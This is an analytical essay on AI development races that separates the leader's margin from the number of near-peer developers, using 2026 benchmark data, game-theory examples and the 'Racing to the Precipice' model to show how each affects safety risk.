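# How the number of near-peer AI developers matters apart from the size of the leader's lead

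## The lead over the runner-up and the number of rivals behind it

Several companies are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), as are countries, above all the United States and China. During 2026, many of the people leading this competition said it should slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday in September. But if only one company slows down, its rivals may overtake it. How soon they would do so and how many would are separate questions, which discussions of AI races often treat as one.

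A developer is a company or state project able to train AI models at or near the best existing level, and the leader is the developer with the most capable AI at a given time. The margin is the gap between the leader and the runner-up, usually measured in months. With a margin of three months, the runner-up will reach the leader's present level three months from now. A near-peer is a developer no further behind the leader than a chosen window of time. A developer eight months behind is a near-peer if the window is a year, but not if it is six months. A count of near-peers, including any count of the real developers of 2026, therefore means little unless the window is stated. The number of developers in contention, including the leader, is n, so a leader with four near-peers makes n = 5.

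### Three fields with the same margin

In each of three hypothetical fields of developers, the runner-up is three months behind the leader and every other rival is between three and six months behind. The fields differ only in size, with n equal to 3, 5 and 20. If the leader stops improving its AI for six months while everyone else continues at their previous pace, the runner-up passes it after three months in all three fields. By the end of the six months, 2 rivals have passed it in the smallest field, 4 in the middle one and 19 in the largest.

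The size of the lead limits how long the leader can wait alone, and that limit is three months in every case here. If the leader wants to wait longer, it has to do something about its rivals. Their number then matters because someone must persuade each one to wait too, check that it is waiting, or overcome it if it refuses.

The prize determines whether the leader is worse off being passed by nineteen rivals than by two. In a race where the winner takes everything, losing to one rival is as bad as losing to nineteen. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) suppose instead that a company values second place less than first and third less than second. On that assumption, falling to twentieth place is worse for the leader than falling to third, so the same six-month stop does it more harm when it has nineteen rivals than when it has two.

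The example also assumes that rivals ignore what the leader does, which is probably too simple. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three developers who each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. When one of them cuts that share to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. Under Gan's formula for arrival dates, this delays them by only about two months on an eighteen-month run. But when the prize for winning is small compared with what each developer would keep anyway, a little restraint by one makes the others speed up. Askell and colleagues also count free use of the front-runner's research among the advantages of coming later, so a rival that has been catching up by imitation may cover the last stretch more slowly once the leader stops. Three months is therefore only a reasonable first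 guess at how long the lead would last.

Both quantities already appear in one company's written commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, has an appendix on competitors. In one scenario there, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that can automate AI research) and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic then promises to delay for as long as it needs to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it stops believing that it has "a significant lead".

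Another commitment applies when "all competitors" that have such a model, or are about to have one, can make strong safety arguments of their own. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can. The number of competitors matters here because Anthropic needs strong evidence about each of them, and the commitment doesn't apply if that evidence is missing for even one. The number also matters somewhat for the commitment about the lead, since nobody can be sure that the runner-up is far behind without looking at every developer that might be in second place.

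The policy does not promise that Anthropic will stop regardless of what other developers do. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, reports the company's reasoning that less responsible developers could take the lead if it slowed down and others did not.

### Why the two get confused

The leader's margin over the runner-up is usually smaller when there are more developers. Suppose, as a well-known model of AI races does, that chance places each of n developers somewhere in a range of capability, independently and with every point equally likely. The n points divide the range into n + 1 pieces: the n − 1 gaps between neighbours, the stretch below the last developer and the stretch above the leader. By symmetry, the pieces all have the same average length, which is the range divided by n + 1. The leader's margin is one of these pieces, so its expected size is a quarter of the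 range with three developers, a sixth with five and a twenty-first with twenty. *Order statistics on the spacings between order statistics for the uniform distribution* (Pinelis, 2019) covers the mathematics of such gaps in much more detail.

An average can hide a good deal of spread. Under the same assumption the chance that the margin exceeds a fraction x of the range is (1 − x) to the power n. If the range from the weakest possible contender to the strongest is twelve months, the three fields look like this:

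| Developers (n) | Expected margin | Chance of a margin above three months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 months | 42% |
| 5 | 2 months | 24% |
| 20 | about 17 days | 0.3% |

If chance worked this way, a three-month lead in a field of twenty developers would be very unusual. Someone who assumes this, perhaps without noticing, will take many rivals to mean a small lead.

Suppose instead that capability has no ceiling and that higher levels become rarer at a constant rate, which statisticians call an exponential distribution. *A Spacing Estimator*, a statistics paper from 2026, finds that among n developers, the gap just below the one ranked i-th from the bottom averages 1/(λ(n − i + 1)), where λ is the rate at which higher levels thin out. For the leader, i equals n, so the average lead is 1/λ whether there are three developers or twenty. Extra rivals fill the space behind the leader, but they also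 make it likelier that someone gets very far ahead, and on average the two effects cancel. Nobody knows which distribution fits AI developers best. The formula also assumes that each developer's capability is an independent draw, which is not true of developers who copy one another's methods.

Either quantity can also change without the other. If a new company enters five months behind the leader, n rises by one and the margin stays the same. If two of the trailing developers merge, n falls and the margin still doesn't change. A breakthrough at the leading company can widen the margin from three months to four without pushing any rival out of the window, so n stays the same. Some events change both. If the runner-up goes out of business, n falls by one and the margin grows to the leader's lead over the developer that was third.

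Much of the formal work varies the size of the lead but not the number of rivals. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) models two states and lets three things vary: the gap in their technical knowledge, the hostility between them, and how much performance is lost to safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also models two countries. If both hold back, the front-runner's chance of winning is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its advantage and σ is the uncertainty of the technology. The chance is one half when there is no advantage and approaches certainty as Δ grows. Models like these can show the effect of a larger lead, but not the effect of a third or a twentieth contender.

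Gan's model includes both the size of the lead and the number of rivals. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against each rival by the same factor, set so that a full year multiplies them by about 2.5. A developer one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other then has a 55 percent chance of winning the commercial prize. With the same lead over four level rivals, the chance falls to 38 percent, and with nineteen it falls to 11 percent. The factor comes from an illustrative scenario rather than data, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But adding rivals will probably lower the leader's chance in any contest where every rival has some chance of winning from behind.

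### Companies or countries

The count also depends on whether the players are companies or countries. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, describes competitive pressure on "each company—and country" not to slow down alone. Gan's baseline has three companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) takes the parties to be, presumably, the United States and China.

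If there are five companies, three American and two Chinese, then n is 5 for a voluntary deal between the companies. For a treaty between the two governments, n is 2, but only if each government can make its own companies comply, which is a big assumption. The margin also depends on whether we compare companies or countries. If the leading company and the runner-up are both American and one month apart, and the best Chinese company is four months behind the leader, then the margin is one month between companies and four months between countries. An argument that combines the margin between companies with the number of countries, or the reverse, doesn't describe a real race.

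### Four ideas from game theory

Game theory is the mathematics of situations in which each player's result depends on what the others choose. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. In Gan's baseline the three developers each put half of their computing power into research, and none of them would do better with a different share as long as the other two stay at half. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it. This one carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, against 6 percent under a common rule that serves the developers' joint interest. (The 75 percent is an assumption borrowed from a scenario, and the 6 percent follows from it and from Gan's other assumptions, so neither is a forecast.)

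The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known example of a bad equilibrium. Two developers each choose to slow down or to race. If both slow down, each gets 4; if both race, each gets 2; if only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each does better by racing whatever the other does (5 instead of 4, or 2 instead of 0), so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 4. In July 2026, Axios described AI companies and countries as facing this dilemma in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

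If racing alone brings only 3 instead of 5, perhaps because the winner of a reckless race has to live with what it built, the game becomes an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do. Both developers slowing down is then an equilibrium, and so is both racing. Which one they reach depends on how confident each is that the other will slow down. Under the rule that Askell and colleagues use, a developer slows down if doing so has the higher expected payoff. With these numbers, it must believe the chance that the other will slow down is above two thirds. Askell and colleagues also expect close competition to raise the reward for racing while others hold back, so a shrinking lead could turn the 3 back into a 5.

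It is hard to tell from what developers say which of these games they are in. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that the leading AI companies could in theory slow down at any time, yet their proposals depend on mutual collaboration. A company would make such proposals in either an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because in both it does better when everyone slows down than when everyone races. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, it does better still if it races while the others keep their word.

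In a repeated game, players face the same choice many times and can respond to what others did in earlier rounds. A developer that would gain by breaking a slowdown this month may keep to it because the others would start racing next month. Repetition can therefore give a prisoner's dilemma something like the payoffs of an assurance game. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a repeated race in which a company advances 1 step per round if it develops safely, which reduces its payoff, and 1.5 steps if it does not. Unsafe development earns more in every round but brings a growing risk of a later setback. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a one-in-five chance of ending after each, so no company knows which round is the last. Repetition discourages racing only if developers have time to retaliate, and Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid AI progress could make the race more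 like a game played once.

### Pacing, halting and acting alone

A pacing agreement is an agreement among developers or states to advance AI capabilities more slowly than each would alone. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for one. Not all safety agreements are pacing agreements. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 commits them to controls and audits but, as Gan notes, doesn't limit how fast the companies advance AI capabilities.

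A halt goes further by stopping development of more capable AI for a fixed period or until some condition is met. Anthropic called in June 2026 for a globally coordinated mechanism for such a pause, according to Axios. The leader in each of the three fields halted alone, so its margin limited how long it could stop before the runner-up caught up. A joint halt can last longer than that, but only if the other 2, 4 or 19 developers stop too.

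A decisive act is a step by one developer or coalition that ends others' ability to build dangerous AI without their agreement, for instance by disabling their computing centres. It resembles what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which Askell and colleagues quote as one "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". But a decisive act is something a developer does with an advantage, and stopping rival AI projects might take less than dominating the world. Whether a technological lead could be used this way at all is a key question about any AI race, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. If it could, the leader in each of the three fields would have the same three months before the runner-up reached its present level, but would have two, four or nineteen rivals to stop, depending on the field.

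## Counting the developers near the frontier in 2026

Counting near-peers requires a common scale of capability and a way to convert differences on that scale into months. One such scale is the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score with no maximum. Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026 cover models released up to 13 August. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score, 162.5.

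To see how far behind a developer is, we can take its best model and look up when another developer first released one at least as good. Google's best score was 157.1. OpenAI had passed that level on 5 March, so Google was 180 days behind on 1 September, or 5.9 months. The same calculation for every developer within a year of the leader gives this table:

| Developer | Best model (release date in 2026) | Score | Months behind on 1 September 2026 |
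|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 (9 June) | 162.5 | leader |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro (23 April) | 161.7 | 2.8 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 (16 July) | 157.3 | 5.9 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash (13 August) | 157.1 | 5.9 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max (2 August) | 156.4 | 5.9 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 (12 August) | 156.2 | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (13 August) | 155.2 | 6.8 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 (5 August) | 155.2 | 6.8 |
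| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 (16 June) | 152.0 | 9.4 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small (15 July) | 150.2 | 10.8 |

Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese, and the rest are American. With a three-month window n is 2, with six months it is 5, and with twelve it is 10. These counts are sensitive to the length of the window and to measurement error. Extending the six-month window to seven months adds xAI, DeepSeek and Meta, which raises n from 5 to 8. xAI would have been inside the six-month window if Grok 4.6 had scored a tenth of a point higher, and Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for that model's score is almost four points wide.

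We can also convert points into months. The best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 6.3-point gap between xAI and Anthropic equals 5.4 months, so xAI becomes a near-peer and n is 6. OpenAI's lag falls from 2.8 months to about three weeks. The first method gives a longer lag because it counts all the time since Anthropic went ahead, however small the increase in score was.

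By December the order had changed. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 23 October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Claude Fable 5.1, a model that Anthropic had released on 1 September. Google was then less than two months behind. On 17 November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third. (Artificial Analysis is a testing firm with its own index.) The same Anthropic and OpenAI models topped Epoch AI's index that month, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

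*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies the look-back method to another Artificial Analysis scale to measure the lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, so n was 3 for a three-month window, which Moonshot missed by two days. When Moonshot released the model's weights on 4 November, it was 64 days behind, well within the window. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the developer releases a better model.

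For a six-month window, n was at least 6 in early December. The count includes those four developers, Amazon, and probably Meta, whose Muse Spark 1.3 had scored just below Claude Fable 5 in a September ranking by Artificial Analysis.

### Other measures, other counts

That September ranking also shows how far two indexes can disagree. Epoch AI's data from 1 September put Meta and DeepSeek level. Six days later, Artificial Analysis scored Meta at 48 and DeepSeek at 36, with Anthropic and OpenAI tied for the lead at 53. Meta had released a newer model in the meantime, but one update probably doesn't explain a gap that size.

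DeepSeek's V3, released on 26 December 2024, allows a cleaner comparison because both indexes rate the same model. OpenAI had passed V3's level on Epoch AI's index three and a half months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses Artificial Analysis' index, matches V3 with an older Anthropic model and puts the lag at 9.8 months. With a six-month window, DeepSeek was a near-peer on Epoch AI's index but not on Artificial Analysis'.

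The count also depends on which skills matter. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average in general capability, according to Epoch AI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months. The leader can also differ by skill. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* ranks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but behind it in software engineering, 164 to 167. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on 17 November. Nine days later, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) gave first place to GPT-6.2 Astra on tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance.

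Public benchmarks may make the followers look closer to the leader than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, using data from after January 2025, finds open models 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. All four Chinese developers in the table release open weights, so if the private benchmarks are more accurate, most or all of the four are more than six months behind.

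Some developers are left out of a count because their models weren't tested for it. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put Xiaomi and Moonshot in a tie for the best open-weight model on 30 April, with scores of 54 to OpenAI's 60, but Epoch AI's list has no Xiaomi model.

### Countries, computing power and unreleased models

Counting countries instead of companies gives at most two near the frontier. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. On 1 September 2026, China was 5.9 months behind, through Moonshot, and France was more than 20 months behind, through Mistral. A six-month window therefore just includes China, while a three-month window includes only the United States. The gap between companies was smaller, at 2.8 months.

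Counting by training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, is harder because developers often don't disclose it. Epoch AI's file has no figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for instance. Such a count would probably be smaller, since it would miss developers who train strong models with little compute. Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay in the *Minnesota Law Review*, that OpenAI spent over $100 million on training GPT-4, while DeepSeek reported just over $5 million for V3, a much better model. (Critics object that DeepSeek's figure leaves out the cost of the research behind the model.) A count limited to developers with a GPT-4-sized training budget could have left out DeepSeek when it was three and a half months behind on Epoch AI's index. In July 2026, the newsletter Interconnects similarly described Moonshot as competing with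 Anthropic and OpenAI "with far, far fewer resources".

Counting the companies that own enough computing power to train a frontier model gives yet another list. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. A company with that much money can enter late. Amazon's only model on Epoch AI's September list dates from December 2024 and was far from the frontier. Three months later, Amazon was less than six months behind.

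All these figures are based on released models, and Raschka warns that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) called it "the first public Mythos-class model", which suggests that Anthropic already had a private one. If every developer holds its models back for equally long, the lags don't change. But if only the leader holds models back, and its best private model is three months ahead of its best public one, every lag in the September table grows by three months. n then falls from 5 to 2 with a six-month window, and from 10 to 8 with a twelve-month window. If only a follower holds models back, its true lag is shorter than the table shows.

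### Why developers enter and drop out

Goldstein and Salib count "only three—maybe three and a half—players" at the very front: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. Some legal scholars fear the number will shrink to one because AI is a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several could. Training a model is expensive, but answering each additional question costs little, so a single firm could spread the training cost over every customer.

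Goldstein and Salib reply that training is cheap relative to the market. In their illustration, $1 billion of training and $5 billion of running costs bring in over $10 billion of revenue, which leaves room for several firms. Following is also much cheaper than leading. They cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months, so a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $600 million in six months and $350 million in a year. Capability also rises slowly with compute, so a developer that accepts a slightly weaker model spends much less. They conclude that a group of followers will probably stay about six months behind the leader indefinitely.

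This is a good argument that the field six to twelve months behind the frontier will stay crowded. It applies less to the frontier itself, where each new best model still takes a huge investment, so an estimate of about three players there is compatible with the ten developers in the table.

The argument also depends on what drives progress. Goldstein and Salib think user data hardly matter now, because models improve mainly by practising on problems that engineers set for them. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) says, by contrast, that closed developers may pull away by training continuously on feedback from their users. If so, a company with few users can't copy the leader's method even when it understands it, and n, the number of near-peer developers, will fall.

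Published methods and open weights push the other way. The claim that openness crowds the frontier goes back to Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). If developers share their code and scientific results, those behind can adopt the leader's advances almost at once. Leads shrink, more groups stay in contention, and the leader finds it harder to pause for safety work. Bostrom also saw an advantage, which is that a small group is less likely to keep the benefits of AI for itself. (Open publication might even slow a race, by making it less worthwhile to win.)

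In 2026, the most open developers trail the leaders. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September the top four models on Artificial Analysis' index were closed and the next four were open. Open models like these mostly help developers further back. A newcomer that builds on Kimi K3.1 Pro can start about three months behind the leader, but it still has to close that gap itself. The OECD also says that open-source development has lowered the cost of entry.

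Limited access to chips can still keep developers from competing. The OECD cites figures showing that Nvidia had 90 percent of the market for the main type of AI chip in 2023, and that three companies had 74 percent of the cloud market. A handful of suppliers can therefore decide who competes, and some of them develop AI models themselves. The OECD worries that they will favour their own products or their partners.

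So far, the OECD finds more entry than exit. The number of developers working on language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over three years, the number offering the best available quality at some price rose from 2 to 8, and developers typically held such a position for only a few months. Not all eight are near-peers, since a cheap and fairly weak model can be the best at its price. The lead in capability has also changed less often than this turnover suggests. Of the 13 models that set a new record on Epoch AI's index between September 2024 and June 2026, ten were OpenAI's, two were Google's and one was Anthropic's.

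An older model, from Naudé and Dimitri's *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), predicts far fewer entrants. Every team pays for its own research, but only the winner gets a prize, worth 1. A team that invests x against a rival's y wins with probability a·x/(b + x + y), where a is the best chance the team could have and b reflects how hard the problem is for it. Each unit of investment costs c. Teams maximise their chance of winning so long as they don't expect to lose money, and a team breaks even when the two investments add up to a/c − b.

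Suppose that b is 1 and c is 0.1 for both teams, while a is 0.6 for the stronger team and 0.5 for the weaker. Their break-even totals are 5 and 4. The stronger team invests 5, and the weaker one stays out because it would lose money on any investment. With more teams, still only the most competitive enters, or several if they tie exactly. But if the stronger of the two teams maximises profit instead, it invests only about 0.8 and the weaker team invests about 3.2, so both are in the race.

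Naudé and Dimitri guessed in 2018 that there were "no more than half a dozen or so" serious contenders. That is close to the number of developers within six months of the leader in 2026, but they were less accurate about which companies these would be. They pointed to Amazon, IBM and Google as the leaders in patents, and IBM is missing from Epoch AI's list. Ten developers within a year of the leader are hard to reconcile with the strict winner-takes-all version of their model. The profit-seeking version fits better, but neither allows for followers who wait until training gets cheaper.

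Developers drop out of contention, usually by falling behind rather than shutting down. Mistral was less than five months behind in September 2024 and more than 20 months behind two years later. But a rich company can recover after falling behind. On 7 April 2026, Meta's best model on Epoch AI's list was almost 19 months behind. The next day Meta released Muse Spark, which was less than five months behind.

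### The margin and the number since 2024

Repeating the look-back calculation on Epoch AI's data every six months gives a rough history of both quantities:

| Date | Leader | Margin (months) | n within 3 months | n within 6 months | n within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2024 | Anthropic | 2.4 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 March 2025 | OpenAI | 2.4 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 1 September 2025 | OpenAI | 4.5 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
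| 1 March 2026 | OpenAI | 2.6 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 1 September 2026 | Anthropic | 2.8 | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The leader's margin and the number of developers close behind have mostly changed independently. Between September 2024 and March 2025, the margin stayed at 2.4 months while the number of developers within a year of the leader rose from 5 to 9. One of the four added was xAI, which may have been close earlier, since its first model on the list dates from December 2024. Over the next six months the margin almost doubled, but the twelve-month count rose by one. Since then the margin has fallen back and the count has barely changed. The number of developers within six months of the leader has varied between 4 and 7, with no clear trend and no obvious connection to the margin.

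Only the three-month count follows the margin closely. It almost has to, because when the runner-up is more than three months behind, as in September 2025, the leader is the only developer in the window.

Five dates are a small sample, and the margin can change a lot between them. On 10 June 2026, Artificial Analysis put Anthropic nearly 5 points ahead of every other developer. For comparison, 6 points had separated OpenAI from the best open-weight models in April. By 7 September, OpenAI had caught up with Anthropic.

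## A race model containing both the lead and the number

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race with both the size of the lead and the number of developers, so we can change one and hold the other fixed. Each of n developers has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ. Each then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). The developer with the highest score, c − s, wins the race by building the first very powerful AI. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

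A developer's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the developer doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Capability and safety share a scale, on which taking full precautions lowers a developer's score by one point. The parameter µ therefore shows how much developers differ in capability relative to that one-point reduction. If µ is 5, the strongest possible developer can take full precautions and still beat most rivals that take none. If µ is 0.1, the outcome depends almost entirely on who skips precautions. Points also convert into time, so if full precautions delay a developer by a year, a margin of 0.25 is three months.

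The equilibrium depends on what developers know about one another, and Armstrong and colleagues solve three cases.

### Nobody knows who is ahead

In the first case, developers know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI was to build or which approach would work.

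All the developers are in the same position, so they choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose one developer cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. With more rivals, the cut is more likely to move it past one of them, but passing one is less likely to be enough to win, and these two effects cancel when every capability is equally likely. Winning is worth s to the developer and a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, so the expected gain from the cut is εes/µ.

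The cost is that the developer might have won anyway, with a safer AI. That happens with probability 1/n, so the cut costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

s = µ/(en),

or full safety if µ/(en) is above 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). With µ and e both equal to 1, this is 50 percent for two developers, 67 percent for three, 80 percent for five and 95 percent for twenty.

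In this model, the number of developers affects behaviour directly. A developer's own recklessness can hurt it only if it wins, and one of twenty developers seldom wins. It therefore has less to lose from cutting corners than one of two developers would, and the same amount to gain.

### Everyone knows who is ahead

In the second case, every developer knows every capability. Call the margin Δ. The runner-up can beat the leader only by choosing a level of safety more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, the runner-up gets at most about s − Δ by winning, and (1 − e)s by letting the leader win. It prefers to let the leader win as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses

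s = Δ/e,

or full safety if Δ is at least e.

This formula doesn't contain n, the number of developers. At e = 1, the leader's safety equals its lead, so a lead of 0.2 gives a safety of 0.2 and an 80 percent risk of disaster, whether there are two developers or twenty. If full precautions take a year and the lead is three months, the risk at the same e is 75 percent with three, five or twenty developers.

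The third developer doesn't matter because the runner-up already forces the leader to a lower level of safety. Suppose the runner-up is 0.2 behind and the third developer 0.3 behind, with e = 1. The third would try to overtake only if the leader's safety were above 0.3, and the leader has already cut its safety to 0.2 to hold off the runner-up. If the third developer leaves the race, the risk stays at 80 percent. If the runner-up leaves, the margin becomes 0.3 and the risk falls to 70 percent, even though n falls by one in both cases.

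The number does matter to someone who doesn't yet know the margin. With more developers the expected margin is smaller, µ/(n + 1), and so the average risk is higher. When µ is no greater than e, it is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). With µ = e = 1, the risks are:

| Developers (n) | No information | Public information, average over all margins | Public information, margin of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
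| 3 | 67% | 75% | 80% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 80% |
| 20 | 95% | 95% | 80% |

Average risk under public information rises with the number of developers only because large margins become rarer. The margin is at least 0.2 in 64 percent of races between two developers, but in only about 1 percent of races between twenty. In this model, counting the other developers helps someone estimate the risk only if they can't see the margin, and then only roughly.

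Even that rough substitute depends on every capability in the range being equally likely. Under an exponential distribution, where higher capabilities become rarer at a rate λ, adding developers doesn't shrink the margin, so the average risk under public information is the same for every n. The direct effect in the first case also disappears, because the gain from cutting corners now shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as the loss does. The equilibrium level of safety is therefore 1/(λe) for any n.

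In the model, risk rises with the number of developers, n, because fitting more of them into a fixed range puts them closer together. The figures since 2024 show little sign of such crowding among real developers.

### Each developer knows only its own capability

Developers in 2026 can compare released models but can't see their rivals' unreleased ones. Their situation is therefore between public information and the third case, in which each developer knows its own capability but not its rivals'.

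A developer with capability x now wins if all n − 1 others are less capable, which has probability (x/µ)^(n − 1). Balancing the gain from a small cut in safety against its cost, as before, gives

s = x/k, where k = en − e + 1.

A developer with capability k or more takes full precautions. Stronger developers are safer because they expect to win anyway, while weaker ones have little chance unless they cut corners. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds something similar in the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built long-range missiles in a hurry. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4.

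If µ is below k, nobody is strong enough to take full precautions, and the risk is 1 − nµ/((n + 1)k). If µ is k or more, the risk is

(k/µ)^n × 1/(n + 1).

The first factor is the probability that the winner's capability is below k. The second is the average risk when it is. With µ = e = 1 the results are the same as the average risks under public information. But when capability matters more and enmity is lower, adding developers can make the race safer. At e = 0.5 the risks are:

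| Developers (n) | Capability needed for full safety (k) | Risk at µ = 3 | Risk at µ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 8.3% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 7.4% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 3 | 16.7% | 1.3% |
| 20 | 10.5 | 73% | 55% |

Going from two developers to five doubles k from 1.5 to 3, so developers that used to take full precautions now take risks. But having five also makes a weak winner less likely, since all five would have to be weak.

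At µ = 3 the first effect is larger. The winner falls below k a quarter of the time with two developers and always with five, because 3 is the highest capability anyone can have. At µ = 5, going from two developers to five slightly lowers the chance of a winner below k, from 9 percent to 7.8 percent. At either µ, the average risk from such a winner falls from a third to a sixth, because the best of five is usually closer to k than the best of two. The total risk therefore doubles at µ = 3 (from a third of 25 percent to a sixth of 100 percent) and falls by more than half at µ = 5. The effect of the extra developers switches from raising the total risk to lowering it at a µ of about 3.8.

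The benefit doesn't last as the field grows. With twenty developers, k is 10.5, far more than any developer can reach at µ = 5, and the risk is 55 percent. Armstrong and colleagues think splitting developers up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new groups could somehow forget one another's capabilities.

The benefit disappears if the information is public. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two developers to five under public information raises the average risk from 9.7 to 21.9 percent. The race is dangerous if just the top two developers are close together, which is more likely with five developers than with two. With no information, the risk at these values is zero for both two and five developers.

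Armstrong and colleagues find that the no-information case is always the safest of the three, which they call a curse of too much information. Either of the other two can be the safer one. Public information can be safer than private when µ and e are both low, because a weak developer that can see it is well behind has less reason to gamble.

### What the results depend on

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016, *AI and Society*) wrote that the lessons for policy depend on the results persisting "in more realistic models and analysis". Several of the model's assumptions affect whether the number of developers matters.

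The most important assumption is that the highest score wins for certain. Under public information, this makes the third and later developers irrelevant, since a developer that is behind on score has no chance of winning. If luck can decide the race, as in Gan's model, every rival reduces the leader's chance of winning, and the leader has to consider all of them.

Emery-Xu and colleagues replace the highest scorer's certain win with a probability of winning that depends on the difference in scores and on how decisive the race is. At a decisiveness of 6, a developer 0.2 ahead on score wins 77 percent of the time. As decisiveness grows without limit, their results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues. At lower values the race is usually safer, because cutting corners adds less to a developer's chance of winning. Decisiveness can also change whether public or private information is more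 dangerous. In their main example (µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9), public information is more dangerous only when decisiveness is above about 6. Their model has only two states, so it can't show how adding a third would affect the race.

The result that developers behind the runner-up are irrelevant also assumes equal enmity. Suppose the runner-up is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.5, and the third developer is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1. The leader can hold off the runner-up with a safety level of 0.4, but the third developer will undercut it unless it lowers its safety to 0.3. The third developer therefore raises the risk from 60 to 70 percent. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the United States would have taken fewer risks in building the atomic bomb if its rival had been Britain instead of Germany. A larger field is more likely to include at least one developer that feels that strongly about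 losing, and it need not be the runner-up.

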